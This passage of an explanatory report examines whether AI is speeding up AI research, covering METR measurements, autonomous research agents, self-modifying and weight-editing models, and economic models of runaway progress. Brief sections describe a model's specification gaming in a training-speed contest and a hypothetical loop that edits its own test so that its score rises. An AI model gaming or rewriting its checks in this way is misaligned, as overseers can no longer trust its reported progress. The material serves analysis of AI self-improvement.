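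METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain the most from AI had the most reason to decline, so METR thinks the results understate the speed-up. The refusals show that many developers now value AI highly, though the earlier trial gives reason to doubt their estimates of how much time it saves.

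Counting discoveries is a way to measure AI's effect on research without asking researchers how they worked. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Discoveries measure progress more directly than lines of code do, because finding a flaw in a program or proving a theorem is a result in itself. But a count must either treat large and small discoveries alike or rely on someone's judgment of their importance. Public records also probably miss much of the progress in AI research, because companies such as Anthropic keep their best training methods secret.

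## Whether AI can do research without people

So far, AI has sped up Anthropic's research mainly by helping people do it. To drive its own development, AI would also have to take over the parts of the work that people still do themselves.

A research project has roughly five stages. Suppose a team wants to stop AI assistants from forgetting corrections by the next day. The team chooses a question, such as whether saved notes or changes to the weights preserve a correction for longer. It designs an experiment to answer it, runs the experiment, and judges whether the result is real or just luck. Then it decides what to do next, such as trying the method in a larger model, testing it again or giving it up. An agent that runs experiments perfectly will still achieve little if it picks a bad question or misreads the results.

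### A test on unpublished research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question and left the other four stages to them. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

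The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, full web access, rented chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on model use. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. But they thought the agents had chosen their data and experiments poorly and had drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

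Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may also have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Bias probably doesn't explain such low scores, though, because the AI reviewing tools the agents consulted found many of the same faults. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have released stronger models since, so these results show what agents could do in mid-2026, not necessarily what they can do now.

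### Choosing a question and designing an experiment

Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions, so we can learn little from their results about how well agents would choose their own. The agents did come up with hypotheses similar to the researchers' own first ideas, which suggests that agents can at least think of plausible approaches.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It sorted its coding agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Between January and August 2026, the agents' output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That small share is weak evidence about the agents' ability to plan, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out.

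There is clearer evidence that AI agents design experiments poorly. The agents in the NeurIPS test tried out their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets and dropped any that didn't immediately work. A small experiment can easily miss a real improvement. If a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, then on 40 examples it will get about 30 right, compared with about 28 for the old one, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so each time they rejected one too hastily, they moved on to a weaker one.

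After a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside the model, the agent working on tables concluded that the model contained none. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

### Running the experiment

Agents are strongest at carrying out an experiment once someone has designed it. The agents in the NeurIPS test debugged their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and wrote code to reproduce every result. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered a question about this were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

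OpenAI has noticed a similar change internally. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel where people answer them.

Anthropic measures this kind of skill with a task in which Claude makes training code run faster. According to the blog Gaugr, Claude's best speed-up rose from about threefold to 52-fold in less than a year. The task suits an agent because the agent can run the code after each change and immediately see whether the change helped. The code is only one part of Anthropic's research, so the result doesn't mean that the research runs 52 times as fast.

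The size of such a speed-up also depends on how much the original code can be improved. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy faster than the best existing solution, which took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Fable 5 set a new record, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the existing solution. An agent that makes slow code 50 times faster might therefore fail to speed up code that experts have already optimised.

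### Judging the result and deciding what to do next

The agents in the NeurIPS test could ask another agent to review their drafts as a conference referee would. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But it also made many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When an outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

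Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to train better researchers. They acknowledge that reviews of two bad papers can't establish this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

People still do much of the checking inside companies. The Decoder reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If so, better coding agents will speed up research less and less until people trust AI to do more of the reviewing.

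The agents were worst at deciding when to change course. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When a review found a serious flaw, they added a caveat to the paper instead of designing a better experiment. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see how much was left.

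Anthropic has a more encouraging measure. According to the news site gentic.news, the company compared the next step a person chose in a research session with the step its best model would have taken. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025, about even with the person, and 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a substantial lead, although it depends on how Anthropic decided which step was better.

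A model could be good at individual steps and still bad at running a project. Each caveat the NeurIPS agents added was a reasonable reply to the latest criticism, but their papers needed a new experiment. A person started every session in Anthropic's comparison, so the model never had to decide whether the project was worth doing.

### How much of the work AI leads

OpenAI's "automated research intern" works under human direction. In the six months before OpenAI announced it in September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents completed successfully.

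These interventions could matter a lot or very little. OpenAI counts an intervention the same way whether a researcher approved a routine request or told the agent that its whole approach was wrong. The count also leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

Anthropic estimates in its index that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of work if it does the work under human supervision rather than only assisting. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overestimated Claude's role would inflate the index. Claude's share of the research, like its share of the code, could rise even if people did as much research as before.

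The rise is too large to dismiss and fits the other signs that agents are taking on longer tasks. But the remaining 74% may include most of the decisions about what to work on.

In September, Naam concluded from OpenAI's data that the length of real research tasks its agents could complete 80% of the time had stayed near 15 minutes, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. He later added data up to October, which support his view that the gap between the agents' performance on real tasks and on benchmarks is widening.

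His figure can be right even though OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent can finish many long tasks and still fail too many short ones to reach 80%. The lower success rate is good enough when a researcher checks the work and discards the failures, but reliability matters much more when an agent works alone. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, all ten will succeed about 11% of the time, unless the agent notices and repairs its failures.

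### How systems that modify themselves work

Some systems already go through a simple version of the research cycle without people, on problems that have a score. They start with a working program and a test, then repeat three steps:

1. A language model proposes a change to the program.
2. The system runs the changed program on the test.
3. If the score rises, the system keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it discards the change.

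Suppose a program files 70 of 100 test invoices correctly. The model changes the program to match clients by tax number as well as by name, and the score rises to 74, so the system keeps the change. The next change lowers the score to 72, so the system undoes it. After thousands of attempts, the program may be much better, even if most of the changes were useless.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this method to search for better algorithms and has found improvements in mathematics and computing. It usually improves something other than itself, so the algorithms it finds help with later searches only if someone uses them to build or run AlphaEvolve's successor.

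The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closer to self-improvement because its coding agents rewrite their own code. It decides which agents to keep by their scores on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. It keeps an archive of different versions and branches out from them, because a useful redesign may lower the score at first, and a system that kept only its best version could get stuck. But it can't alter some parts of the search, and it doesn't change the language model its agents use, which limits how far their code can improve.

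AIDE², from the company Weco, has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, an agent runs machine-learning experiments. The outer loop rewrites the agent's tools and instructions, tests the new version on separate tasks hidden from the agent, and keeps it if it does better. Kirgis and colleagues list AIDE² among the cases in which AI has beaten expert human performance, but the evidence comes from Weco itself.

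The same approach works for some research on AI safety. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which several agents worked in parallel on a problem in alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people intend. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising AI more capable than they are. Wen and colleagues report that the agents did better than people who had limited time. The agents could make progress because they could use the strong model's performance as a score. Much alignment research has no such score because researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model's aims are safe.

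### Models that edit their own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrite the software around a model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 preprint, Fan, He and colleagues let an open model with 27 billion weights change itself. The model wrote short programs that altered chosen weights directly, and its tools blocked ordinary training.

In each session, the model saw its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. Before the model submitted an edit, the surrounding software tested the edit once on problems the model couldn't see. The model submitted nothing in five of the first eight sessions. Its three submitted edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, though the 0.5-point gain could be due to chance.

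The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. It seems to have done this mostly by helping the model finish its answers. The original model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and in one answer it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edit reduced the share of answers that reached the limit from 33.6% to 26.1%, enough to account for the whole gain in accuracy. Fixing this fault is useful, but it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics.

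Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy never fell over the eight sessions, but that isn't evidence that the improvements built on each other. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last one. If the best edit had come before the second-best, accuracy would have fallen. Three different results would come in rising order one time in six by chance.

The preprint also reports that the ability appears only in larger models. Versions with four and nine billion weights added random noise to themselves and stopped working, and the smallest version made no edit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each smaller version had only one session on its own weights, and the 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit under the same length limit. It succeeded later under a shorter limit, which let it run more tests.

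A repair task gives better evidence for the effect of size. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of each model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. Only the largest model repaired any of the damage. It found the damaged block and raised its copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Accuracy would have reached 55% if the model had not also made needless changes elsewhere.

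Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, tried to make the gains accumulate, using a newer model of the same size. In each generation, the current model wrote eight candidate edits, and the system tested them on 500 problems withheld from the model. If the score rose, the system merged the best edit into the weights, and the edited model then wrote the next set. The gains in the five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points.

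Some of these gains are probably luck, because the system picked the best of eight edits each time. If none of the eight had any effect, but chance typically moved each score up or down by 0.75 points, the highest would still look about one point better than the original. Zhang and Li therefore tested the final model on another 500 problems that were not used for selection, and it gained 1.45 points. They give no margin of error. In a similar test by Fan and colleagues, which used more answers per problem, the margins were about 1.4 to 1.7 points either way, so Zhang and Li's true gain could be close to zero.

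Even a real gain wouldn't show that the model had become better at improving itself. The gains didn't grow from one generation to the next, and the original model might have found the later edits just as easily.

The same problem affects *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), in which an agent acting in an environment found that one of its habits wasted about a third of its steps. It weakened the habit by editing one layer of its network, and the edit was still in place several nights later. The preprint calls this recursive self-improvement, but the agent rejected all its other edits. A single lasting change can't show whether the edited agent is better at finding the next change.

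### Who sets the test

In all these systems, people decide what counts as better, and the system can't change that. This limits what the system can achieve, but it also makes a rising score meaningful.

Suppose the invoice program files 70 of 100 test invoices correctly and is also allowed to edit the test. If it removed 20 of the invoices it gets wrong, its score would rise to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, even though it files invoices no better than before. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score would keep this change, then try removing more invoices. Nobody has to program the system to cheat, because making a test easier is often simpler than getting better at the task.

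A system can also exploit a test that it can't edit. The model that set the record in the image-recognition contest was also the best at specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal without doing what its author wanted. For example, a network in such a contest could reach 94% accuracy by memorising the test images if the rules didn't forbid it. The more attempts a system makes, the more likely it is to find a gap in the rules.

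Tests are hardest to exploit in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Readers don't have to trust Claude's opinion of the shorter version because Lean can check it, though Lean can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

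AI research requires judgement about what to test. Suppose an AI system is improving a program that reads invoices. Once the program scores 100 out of 100 on its test, no further change can raise its score, even if it still fails on handwritten invoices, which the test left out. Someone has to notice the gap and write a harder test. As long as people do this, they remain part of the research. They could leave it to the AI system, but they would then need some way to tell whether its new test is harder or merely suits the system.

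One solution is for the system to write new tests and for outside evidence to be used to check whether they are any good. For example, results on a new invoice test should predict how many mistakes customers later find. This would let AI do much of the judging without making the final decision about whether it has succeeded. The method would be slow for abilities that take months to show up in use, and it would work only if customers notice the mistakes.

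### What would count as a closed loop

The loop would be closed if AI systems could carry it from one generation to the next without a person supplying any of the research. That requires four things:

- AI systems choose the questions, design and run the experiments, judge the results and decide what to do next, with nobody rescuing the project when it goes wrong.
- They use what they learn to build a successor, not only a better tool for some other job.
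- The successor does the same work and produces a further improvement.
- A test that the systems can't alter, on material they haven't seen, confirms each improvement.

People could still control the process by approving every release and writing the final test, without taking part in the research.

By this standard, Zhang and Li's system has the right structure, because each edited model writes the next edit. But they chose the problem, the tools and the form of the edits, and the gains were too small to be sure of.

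An extension of their experiment could test whether the successor is better at the work, which is the most important condition. The original model and the fifth-generation model would each write edits for the same third model, with the same tools and number of attempts. If the later model's edits were reliably better on new problems, it would have improved at improving models. If they were no better, the five generations would be a series of separate repairs.

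## Whether faster research feeds on itself

Faster research, like the pace METR measured at Anthropic, can build on itself or level off. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and whether more AI labour can make up for a limited supply of experiments. Economists have a simple model for both.

### The standard model of research

Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computation. In a model that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, the growth rate of S depends on research effort, R, and on how far S has already come:

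growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall speed. λ measures how well parallel work adds up. Doubling effort doubles growth if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because people duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth from a given amount of effort by 29%.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. Suppose a company doubles its research effort once and then holds it steady. S grows faster at first, but its growth then slows as new ideas get harder to find. By the time growth is back to its old rate, S has doubled r times.

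Now suppose AI agents do the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many agents, so R rises in proportion to S. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the last, and slows down if r is below 1, because each doubling takes longer.

A loop can meet the condition for runaway growth and still look gradual for years. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of S then makes growth 7% faster, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If the first takes a year, the eleventh takes six months. By the formula, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years, but the first ten would take seven and a half.

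### When experiments are the scarce input

Agents also need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Suppose research effort is the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute, and the compute stays fixed. Doubling the number of agents then multiplies effort by only about 1.4. With the same λ and β as before, each doubling of S takes 1.15 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes about four years.

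The company could avoid this slowdown by adding chips. In this example, progress would hold steady if the company's experiment compute grew 1.6-fold with each doubling of S, and would speed up if compute grew faster than that. A runaway is hardest to sustain if software improves much faster than the stock of chips grows.

The square root formula may still be too generous, because it lets labour raise effort without limit. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, they get formulas like the square root. Above 1, labour and compute are good substitutes. Below 1, they are poor substitutes, and a fixed amount of one sets a ceiling on what the other can achieve. With equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5, effort is

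R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

where L is labour and K is experiment compute, both equal to 1 at the start. Tenfold labour raises effort only 1.8 times, and unlimited labour only doubles it. The arithmetic is the same as for a research cycle in which half the time goes on waiting for experiments. Near the ceiling, extra agents hardly help, but ideas keep getting harder, so each doubling of S takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

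People can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a company with unlimited computation whose AI can do only a share α of research tasks. With σ as the elasticity of substitution, the company's research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now human labour. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks raises capacity at most fourfold, while automating 90% raises it up to 100-fold. This ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over the remaining tasks. The ceiling from experiment compute doesn't, because automating a researcher's work does not remove the need to run the experiment.

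### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra used a similar model to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's pace of progress. She starts with effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency. If each contributed half of past progress and only software speeds up, software efficiency must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If software contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra estimates that AI has sped up software progress by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

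She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, as in the square root formula. Doubling research effort therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose software used to double every year and now doubles every six months, so that after a year it is twice as advanced as it would have been. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and fixed compute, holding the new pace through that year takes a tenfold rise in labour, compared with a 3.2-fold rise for the old pace. Human staff numbers are growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to perhaps ten times.

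Cotra means that work proceeds as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

The result is sensitive to how well labour replaces experiments. The table uses equal shares and holds compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can raise effort | Labour needed to double effort | Labour needed to triple effort |
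|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 4 times | 9 times |
| About 0.83 | 32 times | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| About 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Unlimited | Impossible |

Labour's share matters too. If it were one-third instead of one-half, with an elasticity of 1, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27.

METR's finding is some evidence about the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5, with equal shares for labour and experiments, no amount of AI labour alone could have made software progress 2.5 times as fast. Either labour substitutes for experiments more easily than that at Anthropic, or other inputs also grew faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its public findings do not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

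METR attributes only 80% of the acceleration to AI, which also reduces the labour required. If software contributed half of past progress and all of the recent gain, AI would have roughly doubled the pace of software progress. Under the square root formula, that takes about four times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate fits the 12-fold average that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. But METR considers those polls very weak evidence, so the match adds little support.

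### Estimates of how fast ideas get harder

Researchers can't observe r directly, but they can infer it when software improves at a steady rate while effort grows. The extra effort must then be just offsetting the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this approach to AI companies. According to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they take software efficiency to grow about threefold a year, labour 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, which makes r about 0.96. If AI increases labour while compute stays fixed, only labour's one-third weight counts, so the effective r is about 0.3. They propose experiments to test the assumptions, such as giving teams randomly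 chosen compute budgets.

Forethought, an AI strategy research group, is more optimistic about the returns. Tom Davidson argues in its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that r is comfortably high enough for a runaway if compute isn't a hard limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

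These forecasts combine r with estimates of the initial speed-up, the losses from parallel work and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, according to the Effective Altruism Forum version of the paper. Besiroglu also worked with Ho on measuring algorithmic progress, so the two groups' estimates are probably not independent.

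Small errors matter because most of these estimates are close to 1. An r of 0.96 and an r of 1.2 are hard to tell apart with the available data, but in the simple model growth slows at 0.96 and accelerates at 1.2.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution. It uses 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards compute, the two are good substitutes, but if companies barely change the mix, they need both.

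Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted raw compute, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, so they treat this result as about zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

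The two results differ because the largest models kept growing. A dollar bought far more computation in 2024 than in 2014, but a large experiment also needed far more. Whitfill and Wu's data are weak for both results. They estimated some salaries from job postings, and their staff counts include people who do no research. They also assumed that every company spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute every year. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

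A different ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because that estimate depends on how many such experiments each company could run. More data from the same four companies would not fix this unless they disclosed how they divide their chips.

Whether growth can run away without new hardware depends heavily on which estimate of the elasticity is right. If the elasticity is above 1, r above 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1, r must be further above 1, because better software increases only the labour part of the effort. If it is below 1, the effort eventually reaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then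 also produce runaway growth.

### Smaller and better experiments

Davidson accepts that limited compute could stop runaway progress but expects it to do so late, if at all. In other industries, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital fall between about 0.45 and 0.87. Applied to AI research, with equal shares for labour and compute, these estimates imply that even unlimited labour could speed up software progress only by a limited factor, from 2 at the low end of the range to 100 at the high end. An elasticity of about 0.7, which one study found for American manufacturing, gives a limit of roughly six times.

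Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Most come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an AI workforce could grow by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making each one cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This is some evidence that talent matters, but it rests on only eight people's guesses.

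His main argument is that experiments, rather than chips, are the scarce input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with models of the same ability. Better researchers could also design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. For example, a company might be able to run 100 small tests with the chips needed for one large test. If the small tests reliably show which idea works best, the company can test 100 ideas and do a large run only for the best one.

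Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models show what works at that size. Davidson answers that progress did not slow over the previous decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the number of researchers and total compute also grew during that decade and could have made up for having fewer large experiments.

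Other evidence favours the sceptics. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. They found that companies could not have developed and validated the largest advances on small models alone. If future advances are similar, choosing experiments better will save less compute than Davidson expects.

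Cunningham and colleagues raise a related problem, based on a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers then raise software efficiency to 1,000 while training compute stays at 10, capability remains 100, because the new algorithms need a larger training run to be useful. The real limit is probably much less severe, but some of what looks like pure software progress may depend on growing hardware.

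Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that the speed-up from extra labour is capped below ten times. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion* describes how such a cap could arise. More compute would always speed up progress, but the speed-up from extra labour would level off once nobody could design the experiments any better.

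In spring 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware, despite limits on compute. Because that threshold is so high, his doubts about reaching it don't rule out a smaller but still important acceleration.

### Whether the loop was strong enough before November

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop in a September 2026 paper. They set r at 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They also estimated from Epoch AI's data on past models that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. At 15%, a doubling of efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to keep growth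 from slowing.

To see how close companies were to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no speed-up at the start, and for the end they used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported by spring 2026. On these figures, productivity rose by about 9% with each point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. They concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

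A 9% gain per point puts the loop at about 0.56 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. This is well above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 from the same month, but both are below 1.

METR's later finding of a doubled pace does not by itself contradict Cunningham and colleagues. In the simplest version of the model, a loop at 0.5 turns each 1% gain from people and chips into an eventual 2%. A company with this loop could keep improving at twice its old rate as long as it kept adding people and chips at the usual rate. If it stopped adding them, progress would slow.

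The conclusion that the loop was too weak depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and the table shows how each would change their threshold if research effort still tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
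| 3 times (pretraining) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the 9% gain would be more than enough for a self-sustaining loop. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the older figure for effort because they did not know how much of total research spending went to these agents.

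The staff surveys from October could also change the result. Anthropic's employees reported that the newest internal model made them about twice as productive as Mythos 5 had. If that were accurate and labour were the only input to research, the gain would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. If labour counted for half, the gap would have to be less than about 2.3 points. A company could check the reported gain by having randomly chosen teams use the older model for a few months and comparing how much research they and the other teams completed.

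Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each use half the computation, and AI cuts the first to almost nothing but can't improve the second. Training then takes about half as much computation as before, and the gains stop until someone improves the second step. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt and think one is likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

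### Gains that spread between organisations

These estimates treat each company separately, but companies learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when gains spread in this way. He uses a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = share of the gain that reaches the next system × boost to later research ÷ rate at which research gets harder

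If this value is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while below 1 its effects shrink. The first term accounts for review, failed tests and other losses between an agent's discovery and the finished model. Gains can therefore still grow with people in the loop, provided they process the AI's contributions efficiently.

If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and share nothing, a gain of 1 at the first company leads to a gain of 0.7 in the next cycle, then 0.49, and keeps shrinking toward zero. But if each gain of 1 also produces a gain of 0.4 at the other company, the next cycle brings 0.7 at the first company and 0.4 at the second, for a total of 1.1. The total reaches 1.21 a cycle later and keeps growing, although neither company could sustain that growth alone.

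Burtsev compares three hypothetical research environments, using the same illustrative thresholds for AGI and superintelligence in each. The one with the most sharing gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, although no organisation in it can sustain the loop alone and research effort is 20% below the reference level. When companies mostly keep their gains to themselves, it takes 6.1 years, even though the leader starts right at the threshold.

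Burtsev chose these parameters to show how the mechanism works, so the dates aren't forecasts. Gains might spread between companies much less than the example assumes. Anthropic, for instance, redacted parts of METR's report because it didn't want to help other developers go faster. But the example shows that measuring one company's feedback loop isn't enough to rule out a runaway across the industry.

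His results also show that feedback speeds up progress even below the threshold. In his mildest scenario, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AGI still arrives 2.7 years earlier than it would without feedback, and superintelligence 22 years earlier. Both figures depend on invented parameters.

### How training runs delay each cycle

Discoveries can't contribute fully to later research until a company has built them into a working model. Suppose a company takes one month to find improvements and three months to train and test a model that uses them. If agents find improvements ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from four months to 3.1, so it runs only about 1.3 times as fast.

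Burtsev derives a limit on amplification from this delay. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company does. With a three-month cycle, the limit is about fivefold. Extra researchers and chips can bring the company closer to the limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise it.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that software progress can shorten the research cycle. They note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the runs could keep getting faster. If efficiency doubles, a three-month run could produce the same model in six weeks.

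The company would then give up some of the improvement it could have gotten from running the more efficient algorithm for the full three months. In practice, companies have used much of their extra computing power to train larger models. A company trying to speed up its own research might choose differently, especially if several slightly better models in quick succession helped more than one large improvement.

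Some gains don't need a new training run. If engineers learn to run an existing model at half the cost, the company can run twice as many agents almost immediately. Changes to the harness also take effect quickly. These gains can keep research accelerating between training runs, but they only make better use of what the current model can do.

Anthropic's feedback delay could be longer than the month or two between its recent model releases, because a company can develop several models at once. In the same way, a factory can finish a car every minute even though each one takes a day to build. To estimate the delay, outsiders would need to know how long a discovery made with one model takes to improve the research that a later model does.

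### What METR could establish about the next year

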